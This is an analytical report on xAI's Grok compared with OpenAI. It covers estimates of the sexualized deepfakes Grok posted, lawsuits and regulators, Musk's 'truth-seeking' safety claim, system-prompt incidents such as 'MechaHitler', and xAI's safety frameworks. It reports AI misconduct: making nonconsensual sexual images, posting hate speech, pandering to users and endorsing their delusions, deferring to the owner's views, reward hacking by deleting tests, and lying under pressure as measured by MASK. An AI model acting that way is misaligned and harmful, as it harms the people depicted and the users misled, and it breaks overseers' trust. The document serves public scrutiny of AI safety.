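Three organizations and an independent researcher, Genevieve Oh, tried to count the images Grok posted. The organizations were The New York Times, AI Forensics (a European nonprofit that audits algorithms) and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (a campaign group that X once sued unsuccessfully). All four counted only images that Grok's account posted publicly on X.

| Who counted | Period | Method | Result |
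|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Sample of 20,000 images | 53% showed people in very little clothing, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Hourly count of posted images | About 6,700 sexualized images an hour |
| The New York Times | Nine days from 31 December | AI classification, scaled up to 4.4 million images | At least 1.8 million sexualized images of women (41%) |
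| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images | About 3 million sexualized images (65%), including about 23,000 of apparent children |

The 41 and 65 percent figures differ mostly because the two counts used different definitions. The newspaper counted only women, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted men and children, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Two million is a cautious estimate of the total, and three million is plausible.

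The figure of 23,000 for children is the most widely repeated and needs the most care. The researchers found 101 sexualized pictures of apparent children in their sample of 20,000, or about half of one percent. Half a percent of 4.6 million is about 23,000. With only 101 cases, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The researchers used software to find likely cases and then checked the flagged pictures of children by eye. They had to judge age by appearance, so they will have mistaken some young adults for children. They may also have missed children the software didn't flag. They didn't see the users' requests or the original photographs, so they couldn't tell whether a picture showed a real person, whether that person had consented, or whether they were already wearing a swimsuit in the original. Some adult performers had asked Grok to edit pictures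 of themselves.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, overstates the study's finding by writing that Grok generated and spread "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material. The number is a central estimate, not a minimum, and the study counts a picture of a girl in a bikini as sexualized, though it may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Even if nine in ten of the pictures showed adults or did not meet that definition, about 2,300 would remain from the eleven days.

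None of these counts includes pictures that people made privately in the app. Grok's total must be higher, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

### Why Grok made so many

Websites that undress women in photographs existed for years before Grok could do it, but a user had to find such a site, save the woman's picture, upload it, often pay, and then post the result somewhere. With Grok on X, a user only had to write one short reply, such as "@Grok put her in a transparent bikini", an example from New Mexico's complaint quoted in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (Vikram, 2026). Grok then posted its picture in the same conversation, where the woman, her friends and her employer could all see it.

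Posting the images publicly turned a user's private fantasy into a humiliation for the person pictured, and showed everyone who saw them that Grok would make such images. Oh found that the five leading websites for such images averaged 79 new ones an hour, compared with Grok's 6,700, so it's hard to argue that Grok's users would simply have gone elsewhere.

The people in the photographs had no say in whether Grok edited them. In January, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI asking it to let all X users control whether Grok can edit what they post, according to the DC Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*. Such a setting isn't technically hard to build, and X could have included one when it launched the editing tool.

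A developer can also remove sexual images from the training data, which makes the model worse at drawing naked bodies. It can block certain requests, or have a second program check each picture before the user sees it. The plaintiff in a January class action alleges that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, skipped the standard filtering of training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Her lawyers argue that Grok could not have made the pictures if xAI had filtered the data. That goes too far, because a model trained on filtered data could still combine what it learned from beach photographs and medical images, though the results would probably have been less realistic.

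Virginia alleges that Grok's system prompt, which xAI published, told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily imply that someone is underage. This guidance is reckless for a program that can undress people in photographs, because the program can only guess their ages. It might be sensible for a chatbot writing a love story, since many people call a 25-year-old woman a girl.

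xAI did have some protection for children, but the plaintiffs in another proposed class action allege that it worked very late. In their amended complaint of 7 July, they say that the stepfather who later killed himself got Grok to make images of incest and rape without setting off any warning. According to Ars Technica, the system apparently intervened only after he typed "gang rape". It then alerted the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports, which told the police. If this is right, xAI's detection worked in the end, but only after he had made thousands of pictures.

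The 14 January rule is the best evidence that xAI could have acted sooner. It covered all real people, so Grok could follow it without working out anyone's age or whether they had consented. xAI introduced it about two weeks after the flood of images began and eight months after the first reports of Grok undressing women on X. Two weeks would be a fairly quick response to a surprise, but after eight months of warnings xAI should have expected the problem.

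### Musk's defense

Musk responded on X the day of that announcement, saying he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." He said that Grok generates images only when users ask and refuses to produce anything illegal, and that xAI would immediately fix the fault if someone tricked it into doing so. The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports part of this response. Despite its headline, the article is about New Mexico's lawsuit.

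Musk's statement about children is narrower than it sounds. He spoke only of naked images he was aware of, and most of the pictures behind the 23,000 estimate probably show swimwear or underwear, so that estimate doesn't refute him. But a week before he made the statement, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, had said its analysts had found topless pictures of girls aged about 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok. The pictures were on a dark web forum whose users said they had used Grok. Musk may not have heard about the report or believed it, but the head of a company facing such a report in the news should have been finding out whether it was true. By saying "literally zero", he implied more checking than he described.

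Maruf's *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* reports that xAI sued a user on 14 July 2026, alleging that he had created child sexual abuse material by using Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images. Musk's claim of zero is now hard to defend, because his own company says Grok has made such images. The suit doesn't prove that his statement was false in January, since he may not have known about this man.

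Musk's claim about users' requests is mostly true, and someone who asks for a picture of a classmate undressed has done something wrong. Prosecutors should be able to charge him. The company repeated the argument in November, telling the Associated Press that "bad actors" had misused its tool and that it reports offenders to the police. The claim has exceptions, such as the topless video that The Verge got without asking for nudity. New Mexico alleges more broadly that Grok was prone to producing sexual material unprompted.

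But the guilt of the person asking doesn't clear the company. One of Musk's defenders on X compared Grok to a pen, which nobody blames for what someone writes, but Grok draws the picture and posts it under its own name. An illustrator who drew naked pictures of strangers on request and displayed them publicly would share responsibility for them. California's law also reaches beyond the person who asks, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* lists aiding and abetting the creation of such material among the violations.

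Musk's defense is also hard to reconcile with his case against ChatGPT, which likewise responds only to what users type. OpenAI made much the same argument when it claimed that Adam Raine misused its product. If a user's request excuses Grok, it should largely excuse ChatGPT. Musk could rightly reply that a stranger who wants to humiliate a woman is far more to blame than a suicidal boy. But the woman in the photograph is also more innocent than any user, because she took no part in the conversation.

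Obeying the law is a low standard for a company that says it puts safety first. Many of the pictures Reuters got from Grok may have been legal in some places, since bikini pictures of adults often are. But Grok made them after Reuters told it that the person hadn't agreed, and sometimes that the picture was meant to degrade them.

### The same requests to OpenAI and Google

Reuters also sent the same or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All of them declined to produce pictures and typically warned against making such material without consent. This is the fairest comparison available, because the photographs and the wording were the same. It covers only a few dozen requests in one month, but the difference between Grok's 74 pictures and none from the others is too large to be luck.

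ChatGPT could also do some of what Grok did. In December 2025, a few days before the flood of sexualized images on X, WIRED reported that people were trading tips for using ChatGPT and Gemini to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. Simple requests worked in WIRED's limited tests. OpenAI replied that it had relaxed some of its rules on adult bodies in nonsexual settings that year, but that it forbids altering someone's likeness without consent. By late January ChatGPT was stricter, at least with the more openly degrading requests that Reuters tried.

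Grok's small number of users helps explain why there are no known suicides linked to it, but makes its record on sexualized images look worse. If ChatGPT were equally willing to undress strangers in pictures, its users should have made several times as many of these images as Grok's users did, and no evidence of that has emerged.

Part of the gap may exist because Grok's pictures were easier to count. ChatGPT gives its pictures to the person who asked, so nobody outside OpenAI can count them, while Grok's appeared on a public website where researchers could collect millions. A private picture can still do harm if the user shares it, but many are never shared. Grok made more pictures and also did more damage per picture, partly because xAI chose to make them public.

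On the images, the evidence for OpenAI being the safer company is about as strong as comparisons of chatbots get.

### Regulators and national blocks

Governments moved quickly in January and slowly afterward.

| Government | First step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok around 10 January | Lifted the blocks within about three weeks |
| United Kingdom | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | Still investigating, no provisional decision |
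| California | Opened an investigation on 14 January | No lawsuit reported |
| European Union | Opened an investigation on 26 January | No decision |
| Virginia and Oregon | Sued on 23 November | Awaiting trial |
| New Mexico | Sued on 1 December | Awaiting trial |

The blocks by Indonesia and Malaysia may have had more effect than anything since. They came days before xAI stopped Grok's account from undressing real people, and both countries restored access after the company promised safeguards. But the blocks may not have forced the change, because British, Californian and European officials were also pressing xAI that week.

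California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sent a cease-and-desist letter two days later, according to Axios' *California orders Musk's xAI to stop allowing fake sexualized images of minors* (2026). He gave xAI five days to show what it was doing. Such a letter sets out what the sender believes the law requires and doesn't need a court's approval. Arizona also opened an investigation. The letter from the 35 attorneys general was milder. They didn't accuse xAI of designing Grok for malicious purposes, and most of them had announced no formal investigation, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*.

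In Britain, Ofcom can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), lists only one confirmed fault so far. Some accounts that had not proved their age could see pornography on X, and the company fixed this when Ofcom raised it. The fault was not directly related to the Grok reports that started the case. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and said it was making no findings on the children's duties it had set aside.

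Ofcom's investigation also doesn't cover xAI, which the regulator decided in February was outside its jurisdiction for this case. Ofcom can therefore examine how X dealt with Grok's pictures on the social network, but not why the separate app made them, even though the app had the weakest restrictions.

The European Commission has to decide whether X broke the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to look for and reduce serious risks in their services. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentions Grok as a risk. One calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rates its spread on X as a "low risk item". She argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough connected to it. If she is right, X failed to assess the danger at all, which is worse evidence about its priorities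 than a safeguard that someone evaded. X could answer that the law doesn't say clearly which connected services a report must cover, and the Commission has not yet ruled on that.

French prosecutors suspect Musk of having encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a March report in Le Monde that Vergnolle cites. She also gives a marketing firm's estimate of 83.5 million monthly Grok users for the last quarter of 2025, against the 117 million that SpaceX reported for March 2026. The difference suggests growth of 40 percent in the months around the scandal, but the two figures may not cover the same people, and a rise in users wouldn't show that anyone had planned the controversy.

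### New laws on sexualized deepfakes

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that websites in the United States and Britain now have 48 hours to remove nonconsensual intimate images made with AI. The main European rules set no fixed deadline. The woman who brought the January class action says her image stayed up for three days. The American law might not have helped her, because it covers nudity and explicit sexual images, and the image showed her in a bikini.

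Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI tools for "nudification", meaning the undressing of people in pictures. Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new rule when it hasn't yet enforced the old one against X. Still, there is a good argument for the ban, because the Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on the largest platforms, and Shultz and colleagues find that most sexual deepfakes of European politicians are on small sites, often offshore. They searched 200 such sites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked about one in six of the women to deepfake pornography. But only eight of those women had manipulated pictures online at the time, and many of the others appeared on pages that offered a tool for making such pictures.

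In January the US Senate also unanimously passed the Defiance Act, a bill that would let people sue over sexually explicit AI images of themselves.

### The lawsuits

The plaintiff in the January class action, *Doe v. X.AI Corp.*, who goes by Jane Doe, alleges that she posted a photograph of herself fully dressed and woke the next day to find that Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She missed work while trying to get it taken down. Her lawyers want to represent everyone in the country whom Grok sexualized without consent. Bloomberg asked xAI for comment and got an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

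The girls who amended their complaint in July also make a more serious allegation, that xAI and X obstructed police investigations and so shielded the men who made the pictures. This is so far unproven, but it would be damning if true, and it is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that it works with law enforcement.

In August, plaintiffs in a federal suit alleged that Grok's training data included confirmed images of child sexual abuse, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Accused of Ingesting Real Child Abuse Material* (2026). The plaintiffs will need records of the data. Grok's output can't settle the question, because a model trained on images of clothed children and naked adults may be able to combine them. Such a finding wouldn't necessarily set xAI apart from other developers. In 2023, Stanford researchers found abuse images in LAION-5B, a public collection that several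 other developers had used to train image generators. Whether xAI knew about the images and what checks it had run would matter a great deal.

American governments began suing in March. Baltimore accused xAI of promoting Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people while flooding X with material it had promised to ban, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Virginia and Oregon made similar arguments in November. All three suits rely on consumer protection law, so the main issue, as in the states' suits against OpenAI, is whether the company misled the public about its safeguards. That issue is more relevant to whether xAI puts safety first than the legality of any particular picture is.

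Jones went well beyond what the attorneys general had written in January. "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," he argued, alleging that xAI had removed standard protections to win users for a product that was behind its rivals. xAI did advertise Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject, so part of the allegation is based on the company's own words. Virginia and Oregon rely on news reports for much of the rest, as Rankin points out. Their suits therefore add less new evidence than their length suggests, at least until the company has to hand over internal documents.

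New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX, in an 83-page complaint (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). The state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualized pictures of New Mexicans, including children, and that management ignored warnings from staff. It also accuses the companies of training Grok on photographs from X without consent and of designing X and Grok to attract children under 13. Faisal (2026), in *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*, reports that the state recently won against Meta under the same consumer law, after a jury found that Meta had broken it willfully.

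That victory shows a jury can accept this kind of case, but the fines may be small for a company the size of SpaceX. New Mexico wants $5,000 for each willful violation. If the court counted each picture as one violation, the fine for 60 pictures would be $300,000. The state could get far more if the court counted every misleading statement or every customer who relied on one, and it is also asking for the profits and for an order to stop.

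## Musk's idea that a truth-seeking AI is a safe one

Musk may mean something different by safety than his critics do. Since at least 2023 he has argued that the safest AI is one that tries as hard as it can to find the truth, and that training a model to be politically correct is dangerous. If he meant this under oath, the fair test of xAI is whether Grok is more truthful than ChatGPT, and whether that makes it safer.

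### The view in Musk's words

In April 2023, a month after registering X.AI, Musk told Fox News that he would build "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe". He reasoned that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it (Fortune, 2023). He also worried that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be "politically correct".

Musk explained the idea in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said an AI whose mission is to understand the universe has to be truth-seeking, because nobody can understand the universe while deluded. He said it would also want humanity to survive, because people are more interesting than "a bunch of rocks". He thinks the danger comes from making a model say things it doesn't believe or giving it "axioms that are incompatible", because "you can make it go insane and do terrible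 things". He drew the lesson "don't make the AI lie" from HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to take the astronauts to an alien monolith and also to keep them from knowing about it, so it decided to kill them and deliver their bodies.

Musk had applied the same idea to chatbots a month earlier, when he attacked ChatGPT over a murder-suicide. "To be safe, AI must be maximally truthful-seeking and not pander to delusions," he wrote, according to Complex. The AI critic Gary Marcus quotes a stronger version in *Musk, Grok, and “rigorous adherence to truth”*, in which adherence to truth is "the only way" to build safe AI.

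xAI also uses the idea in court. In April 2026 it sued to block a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, arguing that the law would build the state's preferred views into AI systems. Grok, it told the court, answers "only evidence and reason, without regard to political correctness", according to Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026).

### The case for truth as safety

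The lawsuits against OpenAI provide the best argument for Musk's view. Several plaintiffs blame GPT-4o's readiness to flatter users and agree with them. A man who believes that the world is a simulation needs to hear that he is wrong, and a model that put truth ahead of his approval would tell him. In the New York study, questioning the delusion raised a model's safety score.

Heavy restriction has costs too, for instance when a chatbot gives a suicidal person a hotline number and closes the subject.

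Honesty also matters for catastrophic risk, since people can't supervise a powerful AI whose reports about its own work are unreliable. Developers reward a model when an automatic checker accepts its solution, which can teach it to fool the checker, for instance by deleting a test it was supposed to pass. When Patel raised this problem, Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier", because a badly designed rocket blows up. He also wants tools that trace a deceptive answer to its source inside the model, and he praised Anthropic's work on them.

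Patel answered that a model could understand physics perfectly and still lie to people about what it had done. He also pointed out that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries while serving terrible governments. Musk said that such scientists couldn't escape the system they were in, and that his hopes for Grok were "only probabilities". He thereby conceded most of Patel's point, which is that being good at finding the truth doesn't determine what someone uses it for or whether they share it.

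Musk's argument is also only an argument against making AI lie, and most restrictions don't require a lie. A chatbot that replies "I won't help with that" has said nothing false. Accuracy can also make the harm worse. If ChatGPT gave Adam Raine information about ways to kill himself, as his parents allege, the information was more dangerous because it was correct. Truth-seeking also gives Grok no reason to refuse to undress a stranger in a photograph, because the person asking already knows the picture will be fake.

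According to Gizmodo, SpaceX warned investors in its filing for a stock market listing that Grok's looser modes, "Spicy" for images and "Unhinged" for voice, could lead to "misinformation or deceptive outputs", among other harms.

### May 2025: an instruction about South Africa

On 14 May 2025, four months before the deposition, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that the country's white people are being systematically exterminated. xAI said the next night that somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to the system prompt of the bot that replies on X, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the xAI statement quoted by Gizmodo. xAI did not say when the episode ended, but the replies seem to have lasted less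 than a day.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company didn't name the person responsible or say what had happened to them. The company promised more checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and round-the-clock monitoring of Grok's answers. According to IT-Online, it also put its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. This was a useful step that few of its rivals were taking.

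It was also the second such episode that year. In February, Grok 3 had instructions to avoid sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump, according to United Nations University. The technology news site The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI blamed an unauthorized change for that too. Days after the South Africa replies, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and xAI did not immediately make clear whether the same edit had caused this.

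By Musk's own standard, the May edit was about the worst thing anyone could do to a chatbot, because it told Grok what to say on a political subject regardless of the question or the evidence. xAI agreed that the edit violated its "core values", but one person had been able to override them for every user by changing a few lines of text.

### July 2025: "MechaHitler"

Over the 4 July weekend xAI rewrote Grok's instructions again. According to Fortune (2025), the company told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims as long as it could substantiate them. Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

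xAI published an unusually detailed explanation that Friday, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that feeds into the bot had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot on the afternoon of 8 July. Staff then ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see which part causes a problem, and blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

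According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread. Musk had given a similar explanation on 9 July, when he wrote that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". If xAI and Musk are right, Grok failed largely by pandering to extremists. This supports Musk's view that pandering is dangerous, although it was his own company's model that did it. The first of the three lines is harder for him to disown, because it expresses the distaste for political correctness that he presents as a safety measure.

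On the evening of 8 July, xAI said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" and that it was "training only truth-seeking", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). xAI later removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published the new prompt. In that prompt, xAI still allowed politically incorrect claims but now asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", according to The Decoder. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, says Grok's training and the material it draws on are also likely causes.

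Musk seemed to agree that the three lines were not the whole problem. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative, 2025). If he was right, the old instructions brought out a tendency the model already had, and deleting them did not remove it.

xAI released Grok 4 that same week, and users soon noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. It didn't do so when someone asked about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder. On 15 July xAI explained that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and so had searched for what xAI or Musk might have said. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about the previous week and answered "MechaHitler". Willison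 (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, recorded the explanation.

xAI changed the prompt again and published the changes. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of ideological bias, reproduces a version that tells Grok 4 to "trust your own knowledge and values" and to reject any vulgar earlier posts of its own that it finds. Nobody at xAI appears to have told Grok to defer to Musk. But a model that consults its owner on disputed questions is not seeking the truth in any ordinary sense, and xAI fixed this only after outsiders had found it.

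### Brief errors, openly corrected

Musk's defenders can fairly reply that all of this was short-lived and that xAI was open about it. The July posts lasted 16 hours, whereas OpenAI took about a week to withdraw its overly flattering GPT-4o update. xAI also apologized, quoted the faulty lines and published their replacements.

Openness after the fact is weaker evidence of care than catching the problem before release would have been. The experiments that identified the three lines took xAI four days at most. If its staff had tested the updated bot on a few hundred ordinary X threads before release, including some hostile ones, they would probably have seen the problem. They also had a famous warning from 2016, when users goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler within a day of its release on Twitter (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*,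 2025).

The remedies from May didn't prevent the July incident either. xAI had promised to review employees' changes to the prompt, but the July instructions came in through a code update. If they reached Grok without appearing in the public prompt, as xAI's account suggests, nobody could have spotted them by reading that prompt on GitHub. Checking how the finished bot behaved would have caught the problem in both cases, however the bad instructions got in.

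It's reasonable to conclude that in mid-2025 xAI was changing a bot with a huge audience without adequately testing the result. We can learn little from the incidents about how thoroughly it tests a new model before launch, and nothing about whether it checks for dangers such as help with weapons. They also don't show that OpenAI tested better at the time, since its GPT-4o update reached the public with a serious fault too. But they make it hard to see how Musk, testifying that September, could have been confident that xAI was the more careful company.

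### Facts and guesses

Grok does well on tests of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests models with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one, and admitting ignorance scores zero. In November 2025, Grok 4 had the highest share of right answers of any model, with GPT-5 second. On net score, Grok 4 came just behind GPT-5.1.

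The test also measures how often a model bluffs. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

According to Artificial Analysis, Grok 4.20, from March 2026, set a record low rate of 22 percent, and a later version reduced it to 17 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57 percent of the questions correctly, more than any other model at that stage, but its net score was only 20. It must therefore have got about 37 percent wrong, which is 86 percent of the questions it failed to answer correctly. On this measure Grok was far more honest about the limits of its knowledge, and Musk deserves credit for that.

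Neither company leads now. On the revised questions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and a version of Google's Gemini 4 has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent. A model can score well on hallucination rate by declining to answer, and a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate.

Grok 4.20 was the model least likely to bluff about facts, but it usually endorsed users' delusions in *DelusionEval* and was among the models most likely to do so. GPT-5.4 hardly ever did. This is the best evidence against Musk's theory. Training a model to admit when it doesn't know something apparently doesn't teach it to contradict users' delusions, which disappoints them much more.

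### Hateful prompts

In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, published a comparison of how well six AI models detected and countered antisemitic and extremist content (ADL, 2026). It used both people and AI models to assess more than 25,000 chats. Grok came last with 21 points out of 100. ChatGPT got 57 and Claude, the best, got 80, according to JNS, a Jewish news agency.

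Models scored higher if they refused an antisemitic request and explained why, so the test favors the kind of restriction Musk distrusts. It also covers anti-Zionist claims, and people disagree about which of those are antisemitic. But a truth-seeking model should be good at explaining why a conspiracy theory is false, and those objections are unlikely to account for a 36-point gap. The score that OpenAI beat was also low. In July the group tested chatbots in Persian, and all of them did worse than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL*.

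### Political slant

Musk is right that ChatGPT leans left, at least on some tests. *PoliticsBench* (2026) ran eight models through 20 role-played scenarios and scored their values from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). OpenAI's model averaged +29.1. Grok's average of −7.8 was the closest to zero of the eight and not distinguishable from it.

But Grok's answers varied far more from one scenario to the next, with a standard deviation of 30.8 against 8.1 for OpenAI's model. Its near-zero average seems to come more from lopsided answers that cancel out than from balanced ones, so someone who asks about a single issue could get a strongly partisan reply.

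*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of Sweden's 2026 election, found something similar. It measured the positions of six models on 107 political propositions. Grok and OpenAI's model differed more than any other pair, partly because OpenAI's hedged more often. On repealing the country's gender recognition law, Grok scored +1.92, close to the +2 of two right-wing parties, while the other five models averaged +0.79. Whether to repeal that law is mostly a question of values, so neither position is more truthful, though a hedged answer at least leaves the decision to the user.

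The political slant of Grok's answers also depends on its instructions. According to The Decoder, The New York Times found that by 11 July 2025, xAI's edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions it tested, though Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. After xAI told it to be "politically incorrect", Grok began answering that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. If Grok's answer to a factual question changes because its owner edited the prompt, the answer isn't based on evidence alone.

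Musk doesn't fully control Grok, though. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Grok publicly criticized him in November 2026 for the people he associates with on X.

xAI's most ambitious attempt at truth-seeking is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes. It opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, partly as an answer to complaints that Wikipedia has a liberal bias. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four language models judge 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments. All four rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, and one of the four was Grok. Wikipedia wasn't neutral either, since the judges found that it favored socially liberal politicians, while Grokipedia favored those on the economic right.

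Unlike Wikipedia's volunteers, who can correct mistakes themselves, Grokipedia's readers can only suggest changes. xAI has not reviewed those suggestions since around April 2026, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026). By March, other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times.

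## xAI's written safety policies compared with OpenAI's

OpenAI's written safety policy is stronger than xAI's, mainly because it specifies who decides on a release and what must happen when a model turns out to be dangerous. xAI published numerical limits, which OpenAI's policy lacks. But one of those limits was very lax, xAI released a model that broke it, and xAI's current policy has no numbers. Neither company wrote its policy with suicides, delusions or sexual images in mind.

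### xAI's framework from draft to final

In May 2024 sixteen AI companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI and xAI both signed. The companies were supposed to publish before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. OpenAI had already released its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. xAI met the deadline by publishing a draft on the day the Paris summit opened.

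xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) listed tests of dangerous knowledge but left the limits blank. For the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, the limit was "X%", with 15 percent as an example. The draft also gave scores for comparison. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, and the best language model got 35.4 percent. xAI planned to publish an updated version within three months, and took six.

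xAI (2025) finished the framework on 20 August. It covered malicious use, such as help with weapons, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. A model was fit for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if it lied on fewer than half the questions in a test called MASK. Musk testified the following month, so if he had a written xAI policy in mind, it was this one.

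A limit of one in 20 may not stop a patient attacker. If every rewording of a forbidden question had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 14 times would have a better than even chance of success. The limit applies to a set of different questions rather than to repeated attempts at one, so the real odds could be higher or lower.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The framework that xAI (2025) published under the law, dated 30 December 2025, kept both numbers. It was most specific about biological and chemical weapons, listing steps that an attacker would need help with, such as obtaining a controlled pathogen or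 making one spread more easily, and describing filters that screen conversations for those topics. Specialists at several organizations, including the US standards agency NIST, helped draw up the list. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on training Grok to refuse criminal requests, because outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional.

xAI also wrote that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark had identified. Its example was reasonable: a model with dangerous hacking skills might do more good than harm in the hands of trusted defenders. But xAI didn't restrict the exception to cases like that, so it could fail its own test, release the model to everyone and still claim to have followed the policy.

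### The version in force

xAI's current framework follows a European model, the voluntary code of practice that the European Union finished in the summer of 2025. AI companies can use the code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright as harmful to innovation, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the law's requirements on those subjects. OpenAI signed all three chapters and Meta signed none, so xAI's choice is slightly to its credit on safety.

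xAI (2026) rewrote its framework along the lines of that chapter, with effect from 30 June. It now covers four dangers, which are the same four that the code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it may run smaller ones after a serious incident or when it updates a model. It also promises to release a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", and it has dropped the passage about benefits outweighing a benchmark.

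This is stricter in principle than the December version, but outsiders can no longer check it. The document contains no numerical limits and names none of the tests it relies on. xAI refers to "risk tiers" without defining them.

Under the European code, companies give regulators their full framework but may publish a summary instead, so xAI may have a confidential version that includes numbers. Keeping those numbers confidential would be reasonable for weapons, where a published limit might help an attacker. It wouldn't explain why xAI withdrew its limit on lying, which had been public for ten months and was no use to anyone planning an attack.

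### The limit on lying

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes MASK as a set of 1,000 questions that measure whether a model reports its beliefs honestly under pressure to lie. For each question, the tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. In an invented example, the model is writing publicity for a vitamin company and a customer asks whether vitamin C cures colds. The tester also asks the question without mentioning the company, to find out what the model believes. If the model answers no to the tester but yes to the customer, it has lied. If it answers yes both times, it is wrong but honest, because it told the customer what it believes.

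The score that xAI used is

dishonesty rate = questions on which the model lied ÷ all questions

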